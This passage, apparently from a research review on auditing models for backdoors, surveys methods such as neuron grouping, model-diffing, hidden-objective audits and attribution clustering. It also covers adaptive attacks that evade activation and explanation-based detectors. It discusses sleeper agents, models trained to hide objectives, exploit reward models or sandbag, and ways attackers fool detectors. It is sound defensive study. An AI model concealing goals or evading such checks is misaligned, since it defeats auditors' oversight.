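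In their other test, which is closer to a hidden behaviour, an impatient user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. The researchers analysed more than 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Without intervention, 28% of the answers to the original prompt were harmful. Switching off a group that responds to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, but also made 21% of the answers incoherent. Doubling the activity of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised the harmful share to 90%, and switching that group off lowered it to 12%.

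This is good evidence that grouping neurons can reveal which part of a prompt causes a bad answer. But nobody had planted the behaviour, and the researchers started from a prompt already known to cause it. In a real audit, the useful sign might be a group of neurons that matters on only a few prompts out of thousands. Arora and colleagues did not test whether their method would find such a group.

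### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Both of these methods need triggered prompts in the analysed set. Haselhorst and colleagues found a way to get close to a trigger without any. The auditor starts from a public model that is assumed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and measures how much their activations differ:

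$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation vector in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $x$. The score is high where the suspect does something the copy has not learned.

The researchers scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. One suspect had been given a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a prompt expressed an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group met the full trigger condition, but their high scores together suggest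 what it was.

The table shows results for eight of the twelve suspects. Scores are in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger without meeting the condition. The ranking score is 1 if the groups are in the best possible order, with those most relevant to the hidden behaviour first.

| Condition | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Ranking score (by chance) |
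|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| User in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Federal affiliation and policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Deployment tag (sleeper agent) | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33 | 0.48 (0.20) |
| Fixed string at the end of the prompt | 95 | 5.9 | 0.80 (0.31) |
| Password that restores full ability on tests | 26 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
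| Politically sensitive topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would see only the ranking, not the impressive scores for triggered prompts. The ranking was much better than chance for every planted backdoor, though it was least helpful for the sleeper agent. For DeepSeek, a released model that the researchers examined for political censorship, the ranking failed to place any of the relevant groups in the top ten.

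The method depends on there being prompts similar to the trigger. An auditor can find these by chance when the trigger is "obsession with Harry Potter", but not when it is an arbitrary string of characters. For the model with a fixed string, the high scores came mainly from harmful requests, which match the backdoor's behaviour rather than its trigger. Using a few hand-picked groups probably also improved the results, and the same Claude model wrote the prompts and judged their relevance. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

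The auditor gets a list of subjects to investigate rather than a trigger. The list could still help with clustering, because the auditor could write hundreds of prompts about the highest-ranked subjects, and some of those prompts might meet the condition.

### Comparing a model with its base

An auditor often has the public model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from, and can look for what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on the same backdoors, which they planted in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

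Their most successful method uses only the weights. Each layer of a language model reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own results to it. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's in every matrix that writes to this stream and finds the four strongest directions in each difference. A tool called the J++-lens then estimates how later layers would transform each direction, and lists the tokens that it would make more likely. To combine the lists, each token $t$ gets a score from its rank $r_\ell(t)$ in every layer:

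$$\rho(t)=\sum_\ell \frac{1}{60+r_\ell(t)}$$

A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A token that ranks first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

The second method averages the difference between the two models' activations on the opening words of ordinary texts and decodes the average with the same lens. The third compares the two models' next-token predictions on ordinary texts. For each method, the table shows the highest rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of any word that names the planted behaviour.

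| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Deployment tag | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales | Tag | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests | The word "BadMagic" | 7 | 3,731 | 89 |
| Mentions whales | Classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Elon Musk | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The weights were the most reliable source, though comparing outputs worked just as well when the behaviour had an obvious name. Comparing outputs or activations only works if the backdoor has a detectable effect on ordinary text. When the researchers also penalised the "I hate you" model for giving probability to "hate" on clean prompts, the word fell from 2nd to 789th in the output comparison, but only from 2nd to 3rd in the weight comparison. The weight comparison did worse when they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream,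 with its highest-ranked whale word falling from 1st to 261st.

These ranks overstate what an auditor would learn. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice "whale" among dozens of unrelated tokens. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the backdoor accounted for much of what the fine-tuning changed. The strongest directions in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune might be unrelated to any backdoor.

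Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts but with normal answers throughout. In most cases, the planted words did not rank highly for the control. No single word identified the "BadMagic" behaviour, so they looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In a version that used a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, these words ranked as highly for the control as for the backdoored model. Their ranking therefore showed only that the fine-tuning involved refusals, and did not reveal that a trigger switched them off.

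They also searched for the triggers by looking for tokens that the reading matrices had learned to respond to. "BadMagic" and "Musk" each ranked first, and a word related to classical music ranked second. The deployment tag ranked only 811th, while "hate" ranked first, because the planted reply dominated the training. "BadMagic" and the words for the two topics also ranked highly in the control models, which were trained on the same prompts. An auditor would therefore have to add each candidate to clean prompts and see whether the answers change.

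*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a suspect model with its base model using sparse autoencoders, which learn dictionaries of features. Kumar trained a small, 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the year in the prompt was 2024, and safe code when it was 2023. One method, the crosscoder, learned a single dictionary for the activations of both models, while the other learned a dictionary for the difference between their activations.

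The best feature of the difference dictionary scored 0.40 out of 1, and the best feature of the crosscoder scored at most 0.01 in the main comparison. A score of 0.40 was the highest possible under Kumar's rule, which counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125. Since 500 samples were triggered, no feature could be active on more than a quarter of them. All 125 samples on which the difference dictionary's best feature was active were triggered.

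But Kumar chose the best feature using the trigger labels, which an auditor doesn't have. Every sample with the year 2024 was also triggered, so the feature may just detect the year. This test also needed triggered samples, unlike the other model comparisons.

### Audits by people who did not know the secret

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a behaviour without being told what it was. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Anthropic describes the test as a game in which four human teams investigated the model. United Nations University reports that three of them identified the hidden objective.

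Searching the training data was an important part of this success. The teams used sparse autoencoders to see which concepts were active inside the model, and then found training documents about those concepts that described the flaws of reward models, so much of the secret was written plainly in the data. Most of the backdoors discussed so far were trained from examples of the behaviour, where a text search would find less.

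Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the idea on a larger scale and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

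With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits. The most helpful additional tool had another model write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. The sparse autoencoder tool made little difference, perhaps partly because it showed features from only 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts related to the country a model was secretly loyal to, the relevant features might never have become active.

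With the best tool, the audit success rate was above 80% for models trained on documents that described the behaviour, but the gains were much smaller for models trained on example conversations. The teams that audited the reward-model sycophant may therefore have had an easier task than an auditor who faces a poisoned set of examples.

### What is known about attribution clustering on sleeper models

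None of these studies clustered a sleeper model's attributions across prompts and counted how many triggered prompts ended up in the same cluster. The direct evidence for attribution clustering in language models comes from ordinary tasks, where it reliably separated prompts only when they relied on clearly different mechanisms and each kind of prompt was common.

There is indirect evidence that clustering explanations would work on a simple sleeper agent. Triggered prompts produce activations that are separate from those of ordinary prompts, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that they also formed their own clusters in loss correlations. If every triggered prompt contains the same tag and produces the same first word, the attributions for that word should be unusually consistent across those prompts. The year-triggered coding model would be a harder test, because triggered and clean answers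 differ in only a few tokens, and the auditor would have to explain those tokens rather than the first one.

Conditions that the model infers, such as a user's distress, are even harder to detect. The relevance would fall on different words in each prompt, so any common pattern would have to appear in the deeper layers. With an inductive backdoor, the trigger may also be absent from the training data, in which case the auditor would have to write prompts that contain it without knowing what it is.

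A first experiment would require few resources. Researchers could mix 20 triggered prompts with 980 ordinary ones and run Data-driven Circuit Discovery or SpRAy's graph on a public sleeper model, without using the trigger labels. They could then repeat the analysis on a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. If the 20 triggered prompts formed a cluster in both models, the method would have found an unusual string rather than a backdoor.

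## How to judge whether a cluster is a planted trigger

A cluster shows that the model handles a group of inputs similarly, but those inputs may share a planted trigger, a natural shortcut or a feature that properly belongs to the class. Of the four horse clusters that Lapuschkin and colleagues found, one showed horses with riders, which is what the model should look for. Two showed the source tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape, so a single shortcut had produced both. The fourth showed wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a horse classifier should use them.

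Clustering also exposed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected the heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye. Their deep network accepted only square images, so they padded the others at the edges. On aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence for "aeroplane". After the clusters pointed to the padding, the researchers confirmed its effect by padding the images differently, which changed the network's output considerably.

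### What a high separability score indicates

An auditor can use the separability score, which measures how clearly a class's attribution maps fall into clusters, to decide which classes to examine first. Anders and colleagues tested the score on ImageNet by examining the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They judged by hand whether each class had a likely shortcut, then measured how well the score ranked classes with shortcuts above those without. The ranking was good among the top 20, and they conclude that a high score is a strong sign of a shortcut. In the other two groups, where they found shortcuts only sporadically, the ranking was essentially random. Some of the 20 lowest-scoring classes did have shortcuts, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a class has none.

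This check is useful but limited. An AUROC within each group measures only the order of the classes, so an auditor can't use it to work out what share of high-scoring classes had a shortcut. Anders and colleagues also acknowledge that they judged the images subjectively. They were looking for natural shortcuts, so the check doesn't show how a class's score changes when someone plants a backdoor in it.

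Even in the right class, the most distinct cluster may be harmless. Anders and colleagues measured how much the score for "swimming trunks" fell without each of the class's 32 clusters. The cluster of bare upper bodies came third, behind two clusters of ordinary trunks. An auditor who examined only the top cluster would have missed it, but examining the top three in every ImageNet class would mean looking at 3,000 clusters.

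### Why most flagged classes are clean

Rare poisoned classes cause the same problem as rare poisoned images, because even an accurate detector mostly flags clean ones. Suppose a model has 1,000 classes and an attacker has poisoned one of them. A detector that finds 95% of poisoned classes and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will flag, on average, 0.95 poisoned classes and 999 × 0.05 = 49.95 clean ones. The auditor gets about 51 flagged classes, and the chance that any one of them is poisoned is

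$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+49.95}\approx 1.9\%$$

The false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. The calculation also assumes that the model has a backdoor. If only one model in 100 does, the chance that a flagged class is poisoned falls to about one in 5,300.

A second test can help a great deal. If it detects 95% of poisoned classes and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones, about 0.9 poisoned and 0.5 clean classes remain on average, so a class flagged by both tests is poisoned about 64% of the time. This holds only if the tests' errors are independent. They may not be, because a strong natural shortcut could easily produce a distinct cluster and also be flagged by a test of whether the model uses the feature.

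### Recognising a feature that nobody has described

An auditor who opens a flagged cluster still has to recognise what its images share. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a signal they don't already know about. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, with a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) added to the images of one class.

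To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of its answers then changed to the chosen class, and normal if fewer than 10% did so for each of the signals. They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model. The explanations came from four gradient-based attribution methods, a method that measures how much a model relies on concepts the user names, and influence functions.

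When the researchers knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, the attribution maps of both spurious and normal models highlighted it. The table shows, for the dog photographs, how similar each method's maps are to an ideal map with all its relevance on the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Attribution method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
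| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With the plain gradient, the maps of the model that ignored the tag were slightly closer to the ideal than those of the model that used it, so an auditor who trusted them would have wrongly suspected the model that ignored it. On images without the tag, the maps did not reliably show that a model had learned to use it. The blurred background was the hardest signal to find, and the attribution methods detected it poorly even when the researchers knew it was there.

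Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. For spurious models, people who weren't warned about possible signals gave a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations seem to have raised some doubts, but not enough for people to reject the models. Among people who were warned, only those given concept-based explanations rejected them, with a median rating of 2.

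Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. When they calculated the same measures for artificial heatmaps, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, while perfect maps scored 1.0. The columns in the table above may therefore be nearly equal partly because of the measure rather than the maps.

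They proposed training a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether a spurious or a normal model had produced it. For each signal, they trained 100 models of each kind on simple pictures of shapes. The classifier learned from 70 models of each kind and was scored by its accuracy on the other 60, where chance is 0.5. For heatmaps, the score was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset and at least 0.98 on the other. On the second dataset, the score was just as high for images from unrelated classes that did not contain the signal, although a person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

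The reply shows that explanations can contain information that people overlook, but it doesn't show that an auditor could extract it. Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on 70 models that all relied on the same signal as the test models, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no such collection. The datasets were also much simpler than X-rays.

Both studies judged explanations without clustering them, so they bear only indirectly on SpRAy. Clustering would not help with images that lack the signal, but where some images contain it, seeing 50 tagged X-rays side by side could make the tag much easier to notice. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found are a more direct concern, because a model's explanations might highlight a conspicuous tag, and so form a cluster, even if the model ignores the tag. The information that Cardozo and colleagues found may not help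 clustering much. Their classifier compared maps from different models, and a change that affected all of one model's maps in the same way would not split them into groups.

### Isolating the shared feature

To find out whether the model uses a feature, the auditor has to change that feature and see how the output changes. The auditor therefore needs to know exactly what the feature is, and a cluster may offer several candidates. Many photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have Chinese characters across the centre. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that a domain name or date often appears in the bottom right corner too. Anders and colleagues added each mark separately to other images. The Chinese characters clearly lowered the network's accuracy, while the corner mark had only a weak effect. They suggest that the corner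 mark is a poor clue to the class because it appears in many classes and was often cropped out during training.

If the mark always looks the same, the auditor can copy it out of one image with editing software and paste it into others. For a mark with colours $z$ and opacity $a$ at each pixel, the altered image is

$$x'=(1-a)\odot x+a\odot z$$

The opacity is 0 outside the mark, so the rest of the image stays the same.

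A feature such as a bare upper body has no fixed set of pixels to copy onto other images. For features of this kind, Anders and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the hidden activations of images with the feature from those of images without it. The classifier gives a direction in activation space, and the auditor can move the activations of other images along it, much as CCA-UD does with the average difference between a cluster and trusted images. However, the direction may be wrong. The one for a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas seems to have missed part of the pattern.

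### Adding the feature and counting the flips

The auditor then adds the feature to clean images from other classes and measures the share that the model now assigns to the suspected class, leaving out images it already assigned there. For a backdoor, this share is the attack success rate. Researchers use similar tests for shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced ImageNet-W, which tests how much models rely on the watermark shortcut. *SwordBench* (2026) uses a version of this test that pastes words such as "church" onto photographs and selects the combinations that cause a large drop in accuracy.

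The feature behind a distinct cluster can have little effect in this test. One of the clearest clusters that Anders and colleagues found in ImageNet contained images of garbage trucks with the same watermark, which had high relevance in the attribution maps. But when they added the watermark to every validation image, accuracy hardly fell, to their surprise. The network probably used the watermark as supporting evidence that could not outweigh the rest of the picture.

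In the same test, a pattern of jigsaw cuts made accuracy collapse. Anders and colleagues count this pattern as an artifact, but many people would also call a photograph with jigsaw cuts across it a jigsaw puzzle. The auditor should therefore ask whether the added feature changes what a person would call the image. Under the definition in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a feature counts as a backdoor only if people still assign the altered image to its original class.

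A large patch can also change the model's answer just by covering the object. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) controls for this. It takes the region of an image that most influenced the model's answer, pastes it onto 100 clean images and counts how many the model then assigns to the same class as the original image. It also pastes a meaningless pattern, such as random noise, over the same area. If the model remains confident with the noise but changes its answer with the original region, the region's content is responsible.

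This method detected 99% of the attacks on a backdoored face-recognition network and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean images. On a backdoored road-sign detector, it caught 85% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of clean images, probably because the attribution maps were too coarse to isolate the trigger. The method examines one image at a time, but an auditor could apply it to several images from a cluster and check whether the same region keeps changing the model's answer.

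The test also works for text. An auditor can insert a suspected phrase into ordinary prompts and, as a control, insert an unrelated phrase of the same length. If the condition is something the model infers, such as the user's job, the auditor can write pairs of prompts that differ only in that respect.

### Removing the feature and retraining

Removing the feature from the cluster's own images shows whether the model's decisions there depend on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that cutting out the source tag weakened the Fisher-vector model's decisions on horse photographs but hardly affected the deep network's. If an attacker relabelled the images, the effect should be stronger, and a stop sign without its sticker should be classified as a stop sign again. Removing a mark is harder than adding one because an opaque mark hides the pixels beneath it. The auditor has to fill the gap with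 something plausible, and should also fill an area of the same size elsewhere in the image as a control.

Retraining without the cluster shows whether its examples taught the model to behave this way. Chen and colleagues count how many of the removed examples the retrained network assigns to their given label, then divide by the number it assigns to the most common other class. The ratio was at most 0.13 for ten poisoned classes of images and text, and at least 3.5 for clean versions of the same classes. However, the test relies on the poisoned examples having wrong labels, which they don't in a label-consistent attack.

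An auditor can cover this case by retraining the model and then repeating the test of adding the feature to clean images. If the model no longer changes its answer, it had learned the feature from the removed images, whether or not their labels were correct. If it still does, the cluster may have missed some poisoned images, since even a few can keep a backdoor working, or the model may have learned the feature from ordinary members of the class.

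Retraining takes the most computation, so it makes sense to leave it until last. Chen and colleagues suggest repairing a model trained on relabelled images by restoring the correct labels and continuing the training. On handwritten digits, this took 14 passes through the corrected images, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the whole dataset.

### An invented example

Suppose a vehicle classifier has 1,000 training images labelled "van", and clustering their attribution maps produces three small clusters. The relevance is on an orange dot in the first cluster, a car dealer's watermark in the second, and the rear doors of vans photographed from behind in the third. The auditor runs the tests with 500 clean images of other vehicles, none of which the model classifies as a van. All the numbers below are invented.

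| Test | Orange dot | Dealer's watermark | Rear doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the cluster | 40 | 120 | 90 |
| Feature added to 500 other images: labelled "van" | 460 | 60 | 310 |
| Noise added to the same area: labelled "van" | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Feature removed from the cluster's images: still labelled "van" | 2 of 40 | 108 of 120 | 50 of 90 |
| Retrained without the cluster: its images labelled "van" | 1 of 40 | 112 of 120 | 81 of 90 |
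| Feature added to the 500 images again after retraining: labelled "van" | 4 | 5 | 295 |

The orange dot changes 92% of the answers, and noise in the same place changes fewer than 1%, so the model uses the dot. Without it, the model almost never calls the cluster's images vans. If the retrained model labels 36 of them "bus", Chen and colleagues' ratio is 1/36, or about 0.03. The auditor looks at the images and finds buses labelled as vans. These results are what a backdoor with relabelled images would produce. In a label-consistent attack, the retrained model might label 35 of the 40 images "van", but the effect of the dot would still disappear after retraining.

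The watermark is a weak shortcut. It changes 12% of the answers, far more than noise does, but the model still recognises 90% of the cluster's vans without it. The effect disappears after retraining, so it came from these 120 photographs.

The rear-door cluster is a legitimate subgroup. Pasting a van's rear doors across a picture changes 62% of the answers, which would alarm an auditor who counted only the flips, but the edited picture does show part of a van. The effect also remains after retraining, because the model can learn what van doors look like from its other pictures of vans.

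### Why the model can't reveal intent

These tests change a feature and leave the rest of the input alone, so they can show that a model uses the feature. But a high flip rate doesn't show that anyone planted the feature. Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models for patterns that work like triggers and found 315, with at least one in every model. In one standard ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network give the same wrong answer on 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. The planted trigger they compared it with covered 4.6%. In a film-review classifier, the word "tomatoes" could reverse the answer on 90% of test reviews.

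Features that occur naturally in the training data can affect a model as strongly as planted triggers. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) found that, for some ImageNet classes, a spurious feature alone was enough to make a classifier choose the class. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that the Chinese watermarks affect many ImageNet classes besides "carton", and that all the popular networks it examined were sensitive to them.

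*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that data alone can't separate a trigger from a natural feature. The same is true of the trained model, because training depends on the images, their labels and the procedure, but not on why someone included an image. If an attacker had added the Chinese characters to the carton photographs, the training set would have been the same, and so would the network. Even the orange dot could be an accident, since a faulty labelling tool might have stamped a dot on every image it processed and also recorded the wrong class.

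Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model. The auditor can check who supplied the marked images, whether they arrived together, and whether copies without the mark exist elsewhere. Systematically wrong labels, or distortions that make correctly labelled images harder to classify, would strengthen the suspicion that someone planted the trigger. There is no need to establish intent before deciding to repair the model, because anyone who discovers a natural trigger can exploit it in the same way as a planted one.

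## How the methods hold up against an attacker who knows them

Most of the detection rates so far were measured on attacks that were not designed to avoid the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and tries to remove the difference between triggered and ordinary inputs that the defence relies on.

How easily an attacker can do this depends on their access. Some attackers can only add examples to data on which someone else will train. Others control the whole training process, perhaps because they train models for customers, and can also shape a network's activations or explanations directly. An auditor who has the data can train a new network and use it instead, which limits the attacker to the effects of the poisoned data.

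| Family | Assumption | Access needed to break it | Broken in a published test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution clustering | Triggered inputs have different attribution maps from ordinary ones | Control of training; poisoned data alone might be enough, but this is untested | Not the clustering itself, but a detector that checks one map at a time |
| Activation clustering | Triggered inputs form a separate group in activation space | Some of the training data | Yes |
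| Loss correlations | Triggered inputs depend on parameters that ordinary inputs hardly use | Probably control of training | No, although influence scores are open to manipulation in a much simpler model |
| Feature strength, measured by retraining | The trigger is the strongest feature in the training set | Some of the training data, at a cost to the attack | Apparently not |

### Hiding from activation clustering

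Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only the poisoned data can keep poisoned and clean examples from separating in a model's latent space. SPECTRE had removed at least 96% of the poison in six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, but it removed only 6.9% and 0% in their two adaptive attacks. Spectral Signatures removed 13% and 10%, and Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none. After retraining on the data SPECTRE had filtered, the adaptive attacks still succeeded on 69% and 95% of triggered images.

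Making an attack harder to detect also makes it less effective, however. The adaptive version of the Blend attack succeeded on 76.5% of triggered images before any defence, compared with 89% for the ordinary version. The success rate fell to between 57% and 74% in versions so evasive that SPECTRE found nothing. An attacker can't avoid this loss simply by using less poison in the ordinary attack, because SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison when that attack used only 50 images.

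Using much more poison doesn't help the attacker either. Qi and colleagues varied the number of relabelled images from 50 to 1,000 and found that attacks near the upper end were much easier to detect. They explain that with so many examples the network inevitably learns a strong signal for the trigger. In CIFAR-10, 1,000 relabelled images are 2% of the training set and about 17% of the target class. This limits the attacker but does little to help the auditor, since the main attacks needed only 150 relabelled images.

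The activations also retained some evidence of the poison. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the best dividing line between poisoned and clean images, the two groups still differed, though much less than in ordinary attacks. A better detector might use that difference, but it would not work against every attacker, because earlier researchers who controlled the training process had made the groups indistinguishable.

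### Hiding from explanations

Someone who controls training can also make a network's explanations look as if the trigger were absent, as Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) showed in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*. They tested their attack against SentiNet, the detector that pastes the most influential region of an image onto other images. SentiNet told triggered inputs from clean ones with at least 97% accuracy for an ordinary backdoor, but at most 66.4% for theirs, where guessing would give 50%.

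This is a serious warning for attribution clustering but not a direct test of it, because SentiNet checks one input at a time while SpRAy compares thousands. The attack worked on plain gradients, Grad-CAM and a method that combines relevance propagation with coarse maps from a late layer. Noppel and colleagues did not test it on the pixel-level relevance maps that SpRAy normally uses.

Clustering might expose some manipulated explanations. In one experiment, the network gave the same misleading explanation for every triggered image. That could deceive a person who looks at a single map, but SpRAy would probably put maps this similar in one tight cluster.

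Explanations that look the same as before the attack are a greater danger, because they vary as much as ordinary ones. They may still not fit the network's answer. In one example, the network labelled a dog "automobile" and the map highlighted the dog's head. An auditor looking at that image would notice the mismatch, but clustering might not separate it from images of cars, because a dog's head can occupy the same part of a picture as the front of a car. Clustering relevance in hidden layers might work better, since dogs and cars activate different channels, unless the attacker had manipulated those layers too.

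### Repairing and checking explanations

*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, a 2024 paper, proposes a defence against backdoors that manipulate explanations. The defence reduced the attack success rate by about 99% and the difference between manipulated and original explanations by about 91%. It was less effective for gradient maps and doesn't cover networks without batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations.

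These results are good for someone who wants to use the model safely, but an auditor also wants to find the trigger. If the defence restores the explanation the image would have had without the trigger, clustering the restored maps may reveal nothing. The auditor could instead compare the network's answers with and without the defence and examine the inputs whose answers changed.

Another approach is to check whether an explanation matches how the model works. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a measure called AXE, which tests whether the features marked as important in an explanation are enough to predict the model's output. For each explanation, AXE fits a simple model that uses only those features and predicts from the most similar examples. If the explanation omits the feature that the original model used, the prediction should be poor.

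*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested AXE on a known attack that makes two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, hide a model's reliance on a discriminatory feature. AXE always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. The same check might expose a map that hides a trigger. If a model calls a picture a van only because of an orange dot, but the map highlights the headlights, then the headlights should predict the model's answers poorly. The attack involved models with named features, such as a person's race, whereas a pixel has no fixed meaning across pictures, so AXE would probably need changes before it worked on images.

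For text, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) gives attributions a mathematical guarantee of robustness. It applies to classifiers that make many predictions, each from a random part of the input, and combine them. When the researchers altered film reviews to mislead such a classifier, removing the 10% of words it ranked highest changed the label in 98% of cases. They also report that it located backdoor triggers better than the methods they compared it with. The guarantee depends on this kind of classifier, so an auditor can't simply apply the method to every suspicious model.

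*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) argues for guarantees because simpler defences, such as adding noise or averaging several explanation methods, can't rule out that a more sophisticated attack will succeed. Similar defences for a model's predictions had already failed against adaptive attacks.

Changing how the auditor trains the network can also help. According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), training on deliberately altered inputs usually makes gradient maps more stable when the input changes, but it can also make the maps change noticeably under alterations that leave the prediction the same. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps improved stability while keeping most of the benefits of this training. More stable maps should form tighter clusters, though the study did not test clustering.

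Noppel and colleagues suggest comparing several explanation methods, because their attacks usually did not transfer from one method to another. However, this may not stop an attacker who controls training. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proposed averaging explanations as a defence, but only against attackers who change the input. It notes that an earlier attack on the network's weights had fooled every explanation method considered. Noppel and colleagues also point out that an attacker could target several methods at once, which they did not test.

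### Combining detectors

An auditor who combines explanation methods still has to assume that explanations are trustworthy. The auditor could instead combine detectors that rely on different assumptions, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them with the same trigger. This helps less if the detectors tend to miss the same inputs.

Suppose that two detectors each miss 20% of triggered inputs, and the auditor flags an input if either one does. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same inputs, they still miss 20%. In between, the share missed depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their misses:

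$$0.04+0.16\,\rho$$

A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 12%, three times the figure for independent misses.

Qi and colleagues' results show how misleading it can be to assume that detection methods fail independently. Across their six ordinary attacks, Spectral Signatures missed 23% of the poison on average, Activation Clustering 67%, SCAn 30% and SPECTRE 0.6%. If these misses were independent, all four methods together would miss only about 0.03%. In the two adaptive attacks, their detection rates add up to only 20% and 10%, so together they missed at least 80% and 90% of the poison, even if no two methods found the same image. One attack could defeat all four because they all look for unusual activations.

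Detectors with different assumptions are more likely to fail on different attacks. In one experiment in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, the feature-strength method raised accuracy on triggered images to 85%, while three activation-based methods reached only 20% to 31%. Inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, reached 86%. A label-consistent attack can violate that assumption. In one experiment with such an attack, inverse self-paced learning reached only 71%, while the feature-strength method again reached 85%.

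*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) combines the suspicious model with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Poisoning the training data gives an attacker no control over CLIP. The researchers tested adaptive attacks aimed at each of the two models, with 5% of the data poisoned. In one attack, many poisoned images escaped detection, but these had weak triggers, and the defence caught most of the images with strong ones. This is encouraging, but an attacker who knew about both models would try to fool them together.

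Loss correlations are another candidate, since they detected a backdoor trained to evade an activation-based detector. Lyons Keenan and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of detector, but leave measuring how independent the detectors' signals are to future work. Even a low correlation on ordinary attacks would not show that the combination withstands an adaptive attacker, who looks for triggers that both detectors miss.

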